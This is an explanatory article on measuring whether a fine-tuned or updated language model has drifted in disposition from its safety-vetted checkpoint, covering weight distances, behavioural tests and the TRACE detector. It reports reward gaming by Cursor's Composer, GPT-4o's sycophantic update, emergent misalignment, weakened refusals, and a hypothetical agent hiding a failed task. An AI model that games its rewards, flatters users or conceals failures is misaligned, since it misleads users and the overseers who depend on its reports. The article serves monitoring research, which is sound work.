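# Measuring How Far an Updated AI Model Has Moved from Its Vetted Checkpoint

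## Vetted checkpoints, updated models and what can be compared

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety tests on one checkpoint. If the results are good enough, that copy becomes the vetted checkpoint. The developer or its customers often train it further, and the resulting updated model has different weights from the vetted checkpoint.

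Repeating every test after every update takes time and money. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that compare the updated model directly with the vetted checkpoint, to show when the two are too far apart for the old results to hold. These measures range from the distance between the two sets of weights to side-by-side tests of behavior, and they can disagree. For example, an update may change nearly every sentence a model writes without changing its choices, or add something dangerous with almost no visible change.

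### What a safety test certifies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests in seven areas, including cyber capability, answers to harmful requests and alignment (roughly, whether the model misbehaves of its own accord). Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and the results come from the final snapshots except where stated. Each result describes one set of weights, tested on particular prompts with particular tools and safeguards.

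OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two cautions about results of this kind. First, the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Second, the scores published at a model's launch describe the version OpenAI evaluated then, so later versions under the same name may score differently.

Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, can undo a good safety result even when the training data contain no harmful examples, because it makes models comply with harmful requests measurably more often. *SafeTune* (2026) cites replications of this effect across several families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks raised the average attack success rate, the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer, from 32.21% to 39.91% across five model families,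 though the rate did not rise in every case.

Behaviour also depends on things outside the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 that involved a modified system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, in the Grok chatbot on X. If only the prompt changed, comparing the weights would have shown no difference in any of the three cases.

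### How released models go on changing

Most updates rely on one of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes modern post-training as a sequence of such stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning.

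Either method can adjust all the weights or use LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total and adds their product to the original matrix.

Providers regularly update their own models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the one released on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers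 felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had full access to both checkpoints and a large suite of tests, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. The company began to roll back the update three days after launch.

Outsiders usually learn less than that. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 public endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they asked said they could not share details.

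Customers also make their own versions by fine-tuning. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, reports that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. OpenAI has been closing its own self-serve fine-tuning in stages since May 2026, but models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI deprecates their base models.

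The fastest documented cycle is at the coding tool Cursor, whose developers train its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the team collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of evaluations and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. Composer has learned to exploit the rewards at least twice. The team at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team found this through monitoring and changed the reward.

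### One prompt, four things to compare

Suppose an AI agent has run a backup, the log shows that the backup failed, and the user asks, "Did the backup finish?" Software first splits the text, including the log and the question, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new vectors, which go to the next layer.

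The model uses the same weights for every prompt, but it computes new intermediate vectors, called activations, for each one. There is one vector for each token at each layer, often with several thousand values.

The last layer turns the final activation into a prediction. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write the step compactly. If r is the activation that reaches the last layer, that layer computes z = Wr + b, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. W and b are weights. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

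pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the vetted checkpoint gives "No" a logit of 3, "Yes" a logit of 1 and "It" a logit of 0, and every other token has a negligible probability. At T = 1, the next-token probabilities are 84% for "No", 11% for "Yes" and 4% for "It". After an update, the logits are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 69%, 25% and 6%.

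Finally, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The result is generated behaviour, which for an agent includes the commands it issues as well as the words it writes. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so a tester who asks both models the question gets a truthful "No" from each. At a temperature of 1, the updated model starts its answer with a false "Yes" more than twice as often as the vetted checkpoint does.

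Each step loses information, because different weights can produce the same activations on a given prompt, different activations can produce the same probabilities, and different probabilities can produce the same text. Comparing weights detects every change to them, regardless of the prompt, but doesn't show what the changes do. Comparing text shows directly how the model behaves, but only on the prompts tested.

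### Access and cost

The table gives rough estimates of the computing resources needed in an invented but realistic case: a model with 8 billion weights, activations 4,096 values wide, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 1,000 reference prompts of 500 tokens each. Reference prompts are a fixed set of inputs that the developer runs through both models. Running a prompt through the network once is called a forward pass, and by a common rule of thumb it takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token.

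| Object of comparison | Access it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both full sets of weights | One read of two 16 GB files, no prompts |
| Activations | Forward passes with a view of the layers inside | A minute or two per model on one modern chip; about 4 GB of storage per layer |
| Next-token probabilities | Forward passes, or a service that returns probabilities | The same computation; about 128 GB to store every probability |
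| Generated behaviour | Text only | Answers written one token at a time, then a grade for each |

Because the vetted checkpoint never changes, a developer can record its data once and reuse it in later comparisons. Grading is the difficult part of the comparison in the last row. Developers often use another model to grade the answers, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds these automated safety judgments unreliable when fine-tuning has made the answers incoherent.

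An outside auditor has fewer choices. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%) returned log probabilities, the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Where these are available, the researchers send the single letter "x" several times, average the log probabilities of the first token of the reply, and test whether the averages have shifted since the last check. Running this test every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices costs $0.14, while a test that compares samples of ordinary text costs $146 and one that compares scores on 100 algebra questions costs $332.

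Tests that use only text output can also be cheap with the right prompts. In later work on output tokens, Chauvin and colleagues look for inputs on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Near zero temperature, a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. Their test performs as well as the log-probability methods and costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

### What a good measure must do

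These tests show whether a model has changed at all, but a safety team that has just trained an update already knows that the weights are different. The log-probability test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, or show what kind of change occurred.

The team needs a measure that rises when the model's dispositions change. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The measure must stay low when dispositions have not changed, even if the model's answers get shorter or its French improves. It also has to work before anyone sees harm. With GPT-4o, the decisive evidence came from two days of public use. Finally, the measure must be practical to run at every checkpoint, which on Composer's schedule can mean almost five times a day.

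The first two requirements are in tension. Extreme sensitivity is easy to get, as the single letter "x" shows, but a measure that reacts to every training step will also react to the harmless ones.

### How to score a measure

Suppose a team has ten updated models and knows from long testing that four are dangerous and six are safe. On some measure, the dangerous ones score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the safe ones score 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The team flags any model that scores 5 or more.

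The false negative rate is the share of dangerous models that the monitor misses. Here it misses one of the four, which scored 3, so the rate is 25%. The false positive rate is the share of safe models that the monitor flags. It flags one of the six, which scored 5, so the rate is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch every dangerous model but double the false positive rate to 33%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the measure without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The dangerous models that scored 9, 7 and 6 rank higher in all 18 of their pairs, and the one that scored 3 ranks higher in four of its six, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Chauvin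 and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well tests distinguish altered models from unaltered ones. On 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, their log-probability test reached 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and the text comparison 0.670.

A monitor with high overall accuracy can still miss many dangerous checkpoints, which are the errors that matter most. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests several monitors on checkpoints that include 217 dangerous ones. A monitor that uses a single number gives the right verdict 88.7% of the time, but it misses about 41 of the dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 18.9%. The best version misses 4, a false negative rate of 1.8%, and has a false positive rate of 2.0%. At that false positive rate, a developer who checked a new, harmless checkpoint every five hours would get about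 35 false alarms a year.

Some measures are used to predict an amount rather than to sort models into two groups. R-squared is the share of the variation in that amount that the predictions account for. Suppose four updated models deceive users in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of test conversations, and a measure had predicted 3%, 4%, 5% and 8%. The true rates average 5%, and their squared distances from that average sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The squared errors of the predictions sum to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. R-squared is therefore 1 − 2/20, or 0.90.

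*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tests how well KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. R-squared was 0.96 with a small image classifier and 0.71 with language models. Forgetting in these experiments means lower scores on benchmarks of older skills, so neither figure shows how well KL divergence would predict a change in disposition.

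## What counts as a change in disposition

Tests of older skills show what a model can still do, but safety depends just as much on what it tends to do. To find out whether an update changed those tendencies, a team needs a quantitative definition of such a change.

### From fragile glass to probabilities

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, so its fragility can't consist in anything it has done. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to occur. This analysis has trouble with a glass wrapped in packing material, which wouldn't break if struck but which most people would still call fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Manley and Wasserman avoid the problem by saying that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a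 suitable proportion of the specific cases that fall under C. Their version also allows for degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another.

Proportions suit language models, which pick their words partly at random. A model's dispositions form a map from kinds of situation to probabilities of action. Let s be a kind of situation, such as "a task has failed and the user asks how it went", and let a be a kind of action, such as "claims that the task succeeded". Then

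d(s, a) = Σₓ q(x) · P(a | x)

Here x ranges over the prompts that belong to s, q(x) is the weight of each prompt (the weights sum to 1), and P(a | x) is the probability that the model's response to x counts as a. Suppose four equally weighted prompts ask about a failed backup in different words, and the model's probabilities of falsely reporting success are 0%, 1%, 1% and 2%. Then d is 1%, and an update changes the disposition if it changes d.

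Someone has to choose how much each possible case counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious difficulty for Manley and Wasserman, because it is hard to say what makes one proportion of possible cases larger than another. A safety team makes this choice when it picks its prompts, and another team could reasonably pick different ones. A system prompt or an output filter can also mask a tendency that is still in the model's weights, so a fair comparison runs both models with the same system prompt and filters.

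A capability is what a model can do when it tries. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) mathematically distinguish capabilities from tendencies, which they call "propensities". More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but a tendency can lower it by being too weak or too strong. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

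Losing a capability can look like a change in disposition. A model that has forgotten some chemistry will give false answers about chemistry without being any more inclined to deceive.

Surface statistics, such as length, tone and formatting, can change a great deal while the model's choices stay the same. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. That increase doesn't show whether the model's honesty changed. A single output is also weak evidence of a change, because a model whose deception rate stays at 1% will deceive about once in every hundred tries both before and after the update.

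### Three test updates

This example uses a hypothetical agent that carries out computing jobs and reports on them. A self-serving action is one that puts the agent ahead of the user. In ordinary work, that means talking the user into giving it more access than the job needs. After a failure, it means hiding the failure. Three hypothetical updates start from the same vetted checkpoint. The style update shortens every answer without changing the agent's choices, the conditional update makes the agent deceive users in one rare situation, and the broad update makes it slightly more self-interested everywhere. The percentages in the last four columns are probabilities of the self-serving action.

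| Kind of situation | Share of conversations | Vetted checkpoint | Style update | Conditional update | Broad update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 95% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Task failed, log survives | 4.99% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Task failed, log lost | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 90% | 3% |
| *Average answer length* | | 200 words | 80 words | 200 words | 200 words |

Over a million conversations, the style update changes almost every answer but adds no self-serving acts. The broad update raises the number of such acts from 10,000 to 30,000. The conditional update adds 89, because the log is lost in only 100 of these conversations. The style update affects the most answers, followed by the broad update and then the conditional update.

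The order reverses if we measure each update by its largest change in probability in any one kind of situation. That change is 89 percentage points for the conditional update, 2 for the broad update and 0 for the style update.

Averaged over all conversations, the broad update moves the probability by 2 points and the conditional update moves it by only 0.0089, so the broad update ranks first. The average is the right measure for a team worried about the total amount of petty dishonesty, but the maximum matters more if one lie about a lost log could cause a hospital to lose its records. The style update ranks last on both, so a measure that ranks it first is tracking something other than a change in disposition.

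Real updates combine these kinds of change. Kempf and colleagues also examined a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68, and it gave harmful advice on just 3.4% of the test prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment. As a control, Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

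The team used GPT-4o as a judge to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The coherence threshold is meant to keep out gibberish, so an answer that scores 20 for alignment but only 40 for coherence doesn't count. The choice of prompts alone more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers, from 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance to 20% on eight selected questions.

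The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical answers under different judges and threshold rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on innocuous but odd data, and got rates of 5.9% with unpopular tastes in art and design and 4.5% with toilet humour. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that the training data contained anything harmful. The security-course result is also uncertain, at least in smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, insecure code gave rates of 1.8% to 5.2% and the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

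The most thorough measurements so far come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight behaviours, among them deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any from the domain of the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a matched benign update, a control model that gets the same training on harmless versions of the same data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their score is

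Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 50% to 60% scores 0.2, a fifth of the room that was left. The matched benign updates scored close to zero. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the harmful ones ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need care. LoRA reached less of the Qwen model than of the others, and the Ministral model lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so part of its score may reflect lost ability.

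In the same experiment, Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of those pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on Betley's questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. In the terms used above, the eight questions sample too few rows of the table.

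### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data isn't malicious. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers. Fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, though less.

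Later work found that even the lesser effect of harmless data can be large. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that gave almost no unsafe answers on 100 harmless examples. The unsafe rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The models had kept most of their knowledge but changed how they used it. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the unsafe rate without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still recognize harmful requests, but that fine-tuning has broken the link between recognizing them and refusing them.

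Training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* followed four small models through five passes over each of five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then rarer. By the end, two models with 8 billion weights each were about as safe as before, one with 4 billion was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. Some of the apparent damage arose because automated judges have trouble with incoherent answers. Models trained on multiple-choice questions had begun to answer everything with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

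Released medical models show the same spread. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A developer who knows only that the training data were harmless cannot predict whether the model will refuse more or less often.

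### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Sycophancy fits the definition well because the situation is a user voicing a doubt, a grievance or a rash plan, and the action is endorsing it. OpenAI published no before-and-after rates, so the size of the change is unknown.

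The update looked good on offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users, but the people at risk here were ordinary users whom the model agreed with when it shouldn't have. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

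Some of the expert testers were mainly concerned about tone and style. They had noticed the surface features that changed along with the model's disposition. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good metrics and launched the update.

The night before it began the rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. In the philosophers' terms, the new prompt masked the disposition and the rollback removed it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy in its deployment process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

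### Do models have stable dispositions at all?

Language models may lack the stable dispositions that this section presupposes. A person will usually answer a question the same way in an essay as in casual conversation, but models' answers are far less consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, putting the same questions plainly or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The rates at which the models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In *EigenBench* (2025), which scored five models under five persona prompts, the persona accounted for 79% of the variance and the model for 21%. Answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o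 and DeepSeek-V3, asked to pick an emoji for a tweet, gave inconsistent answers across five runs on more than half of the queries.

The emoji result is the easiest to answer, because a model's outputs can vary while its probabilities stay fixed. If a model gives its most common answer 87% of the time, five runs will all give that answer only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The other findings do count against the idea that a model has the same values in every situation, but the definition above doesn't assume that it does. The definition assigns a separate probability to each kind of situation, and writing a Reddit post can be a different kind from writing a news article. Trhlik and colleagues describe the shifts as structured rather than random, and their term "context-indexed family of stances" expresses nearly the same idea.

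The reply works only if the probabilities are steady within each kind of situation, and there is decent evidence that they are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, rewording a question or changing the temperature affected the models' choices far less than changing the context did. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back.

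However, if dispositions are specific to situations, as the reply implies, a good result in one situation gives only limited assurance about the next. The vetted checkpoint's own safety tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

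## Distance between weights: size and direction

Comparing weights requires no prompts, so a team doesn't have to choose which situations to test. The team subtracts one file from the other and gets the exact change to every weight. The result is a list of billions of small numbers, which is hard to interpret.

### Three measures of size

Suppose that one small weight matrix is [0.50, 0.20; −0.10, 0.40] in the vetted checkpoint, with a semicolon between the rows, and [0.52, 0.21; −0.09, 0.42] in the updated model. The change is

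ΔW = [0.02, 0.01; 0.01, 0.02]

The L1 norm adds up the changes and ignores their signs: 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06. The L2 norm (for a matrix, the Frobenius norm) squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root: √0.001 ≈ 0.032. Squaring gives a few large changes more influence than many small ones.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. A layer multiplies the incoming activation by its weight matrix, so ΔW times the activation is the change in the layer's output. For the activation (1, 1), the change is (0.03, 0.03), which is 0.03 times as long as the activation. For (1, −1), the change is (0.01, −0.01), which is 0.01 times as long. No activation gives a factor above 0.03, so the spectral norm is 0.03. The same update can therefore affect one prompt three times as much as another, and none of the three norms shows which prompts it affects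 most.

### Why size misleads

Some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour. For example, suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero, and the result is then multiplied by a second weight of 0.4. An input of 2 becomes 1 and then 0.4. If someone multiplies the first weight by 10 and divides the second by 10, the output stays the same for every input, but the L2 distance between the two versions is about 4.5. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections also preserves the output. LoRA has a similar ambiguity because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product, so a fair comparison uses the product.

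Ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces such disguised copies, because it starts from the vetted weights and changes them only slightly. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked this with the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the cosine between their weights was at least 0.99. However, the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main published version of its supposed base model. A team should therefore confirm that the updated model descends from the vetted checkpoint before measuring anything else.

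Weights also differ in how much they affect the output. If a weight multiplies an activation that is usually around 100, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 1. If another weight multiplies an activation of around 0.01, raising that weight by 1 raises the output by only about 0.01. The second change is a hundred times larger but has a hundredth of the effect. Fisher weighting, the subject of the next section, is meant to correct for this.

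Experiments confirm that updates of equal size can have very different effects. In one of Altaf's tests, a random update as large as a real post-training update cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60% to 5%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was only weakly related to forgetting.

The norm reflects how much training took place. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, saved 300 checkpoints after 10 to 200 steps of training on harmful answers, refusals or ordinary tasks. The norm grew substantially in all three cases. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained some LoRA updates to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. The two kinds were the same size after the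 same number of steps. In a pilot with six updates, a classifier using only their norms had an AUROC of 0.275, worse than guessing.

### Why reinforcement learning looks sparse

Another approach is to count how many weights changed. By this measure, reinforcement learning seems to alter the model much less than supervised fine-tuning does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning typically leaves 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% unchanged.

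Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The next number it can represent above 0.015625 is about 0.015747. If an update adds less than half that difference (about 0.000061) to a weight of 0.015625, the result rounds back to the old value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that an update generally disappears if it is smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

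A single step of reinforcement learning usually changes a weight by far less than that threshold. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, most weights are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size and most one-step updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Even with updates of 0.000001, a weight of 0.015625 would need about 61 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

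Training software often keeps a second copy of the weights in the more precise float32 format, where small updates can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies during reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. On average, a step changed more than 99% of the float32 weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in float32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

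The learning rate also affects how many weights change. Adam, the usual optimizer, takes steps roughly the size of the learning rate, and reinforcement learning typically needs a lower rate than supervised fine-tuning to stay stable. A count of changed weights therefore reflects the training settings and the number format at least as much as what the model learned. Still, the deployed model uses the rounded weights, so a change that rounding erases can't alter its behaviour. A team should compare the files it will deploy.

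### From shape to direction

Researchers also describe the shape of an update by its stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. In the example, it is 0.001/0.0009, or 1.11. A value close to 1 means that one direction accounts for most of the change. Altaf found that a supervised update to a small Qwen model had a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of random noise, so real updates are far from random. But instruction data, Wikipedia articles and Python code all gave nearly the same value. Preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, gave a lower value, but it was almost the same whether the labels were real or half had been randomly swapped. A comparison that kept the signs of the changes did distinguish real labels from swapped ones.

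Reversing the sign of every weight change leaves the norms and the stable rank the same. But if a small update makes a model slightly more honest, its reverse will tend to make the model slightly less honest, so a measure of disposition needs to distinguish the two.

*Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023) popularized the idea that a weight difference is a meaningful direction. It defines a task vector as a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights. Adding this vector to the original model improves its performance on the fine-tuning task, and researchers can also negate task vectors or add several together.

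Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, suggest using weight arithmetic to monitor updates. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract the second update from the first to get a direction in weight space for that behaviour. A developer can then measure the cosine between this direction and each new update. Fierro and Roger present preliminary evidence that an "evil" direction obtained this way can reveal emergent misalignment.

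The result depends heavily on how a team finds the direction. Nadaf used the gradient at the original model, the direction that most quickly makes misaligned answers more probable. The finished updates of three misaligned models matched this gradient's direction less closely than a single training step on harmless chat data did, so a monitor based on it would have ranked the harmless step as more suspicious. The gradient describes only the first small movement away from the vetted checkpoint, whereas Fierro and Roger use differences between models that have finished training.

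The training method can also interfere. In Paul's main experiment, the axis of greatest variation among the preference-trained updates perfectly separated the two objectives and had almost no correlation with training time. Paul then took a classifier trained on such updates and tested it on updates made by writing a direction from the activations straight into the LoRA weights. The classifier gave all of these a lower suspicion score than every preference-trained update, for an AUROC of 0.00. This test was extreme, because the models with directly written updates could no longer produce coherent text.

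### TRACE, step by step

The most developed measure of direction is TRACE, which Bao and colleagues designed to detect supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers.

1. **Update vector.** Subtract the vetted weights from the updated ones, or for LoRA multiply out the added matrices. Then join the changes from the chosen matrices into one long vector, x. Bao and colleagues use two of the matrices in each attention layer, the query and value projections.
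2. **Reference prototypes.** Fine-tune copies of the vetted checkpoint on harmful requests with compliant answers, other copies on harmful requests with refusals, and others on ordinary chat, mathematics and code. Average the update vectors within each group. The harmful average is the harmful prototype, μ_C, and the midpoint of the other two averages is the non-harmful prototype, μ_N.
3. **Fit.** Find the amounts γ_C and γ_N, neither of them negative, that make γ_C·μ_C + γ_N·μ_N as close as possible to x. This is nonnegative least squares.
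4. **Score.** Divide the harmful amount by the total:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the harmful prototype is [0.02, 0; 0, 0.02] and the non-harmful one is [0, 0.02; 0.02, 0]. The ΔW from the earlier example equals the first plus half of the second, so its score is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Doubling the update doubles both amounts and leaves the score at 0.67. Reversing the update's sign makes the best nonnegative amounts zero, so the score falls to 0.

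TRACE does not measure the part of an update that resembles neither kind of reference training, however large that part is. In the example, adding any multiple of [0.01, 0; 0, −0.01] to the update leaves the score at 0.67, because that matrix is perpendicular to both prototypes.

### How well TRACE works

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. They fine-tuned each on sets of 100 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%, and produced 760 updated models. The Spearman correlation between the harmful share and the TRACE score was 0.986 to 0.992. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the updated models by either measure gives the same order.

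Training data with a higher share of harmful examples also contains more harmful prompts, so the score might have reflected only the prompts' topic. To rule this out, the team trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the score rose for the models that learned to comply and generally fell for those that learned to refuse.

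The team also compared TRACE with five other methods. One uses the update's Frobenius norm, and another uses spectral statistics like those Paul studied. A third adapts the singular-vector method from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), described below. CANARY compares activations on fixed prompts, and PEFTGuard is a neural network trained to recognize harmful updates. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models.

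| Method | Same data sources | Matched refusals | Different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Singular vectors (adapted) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
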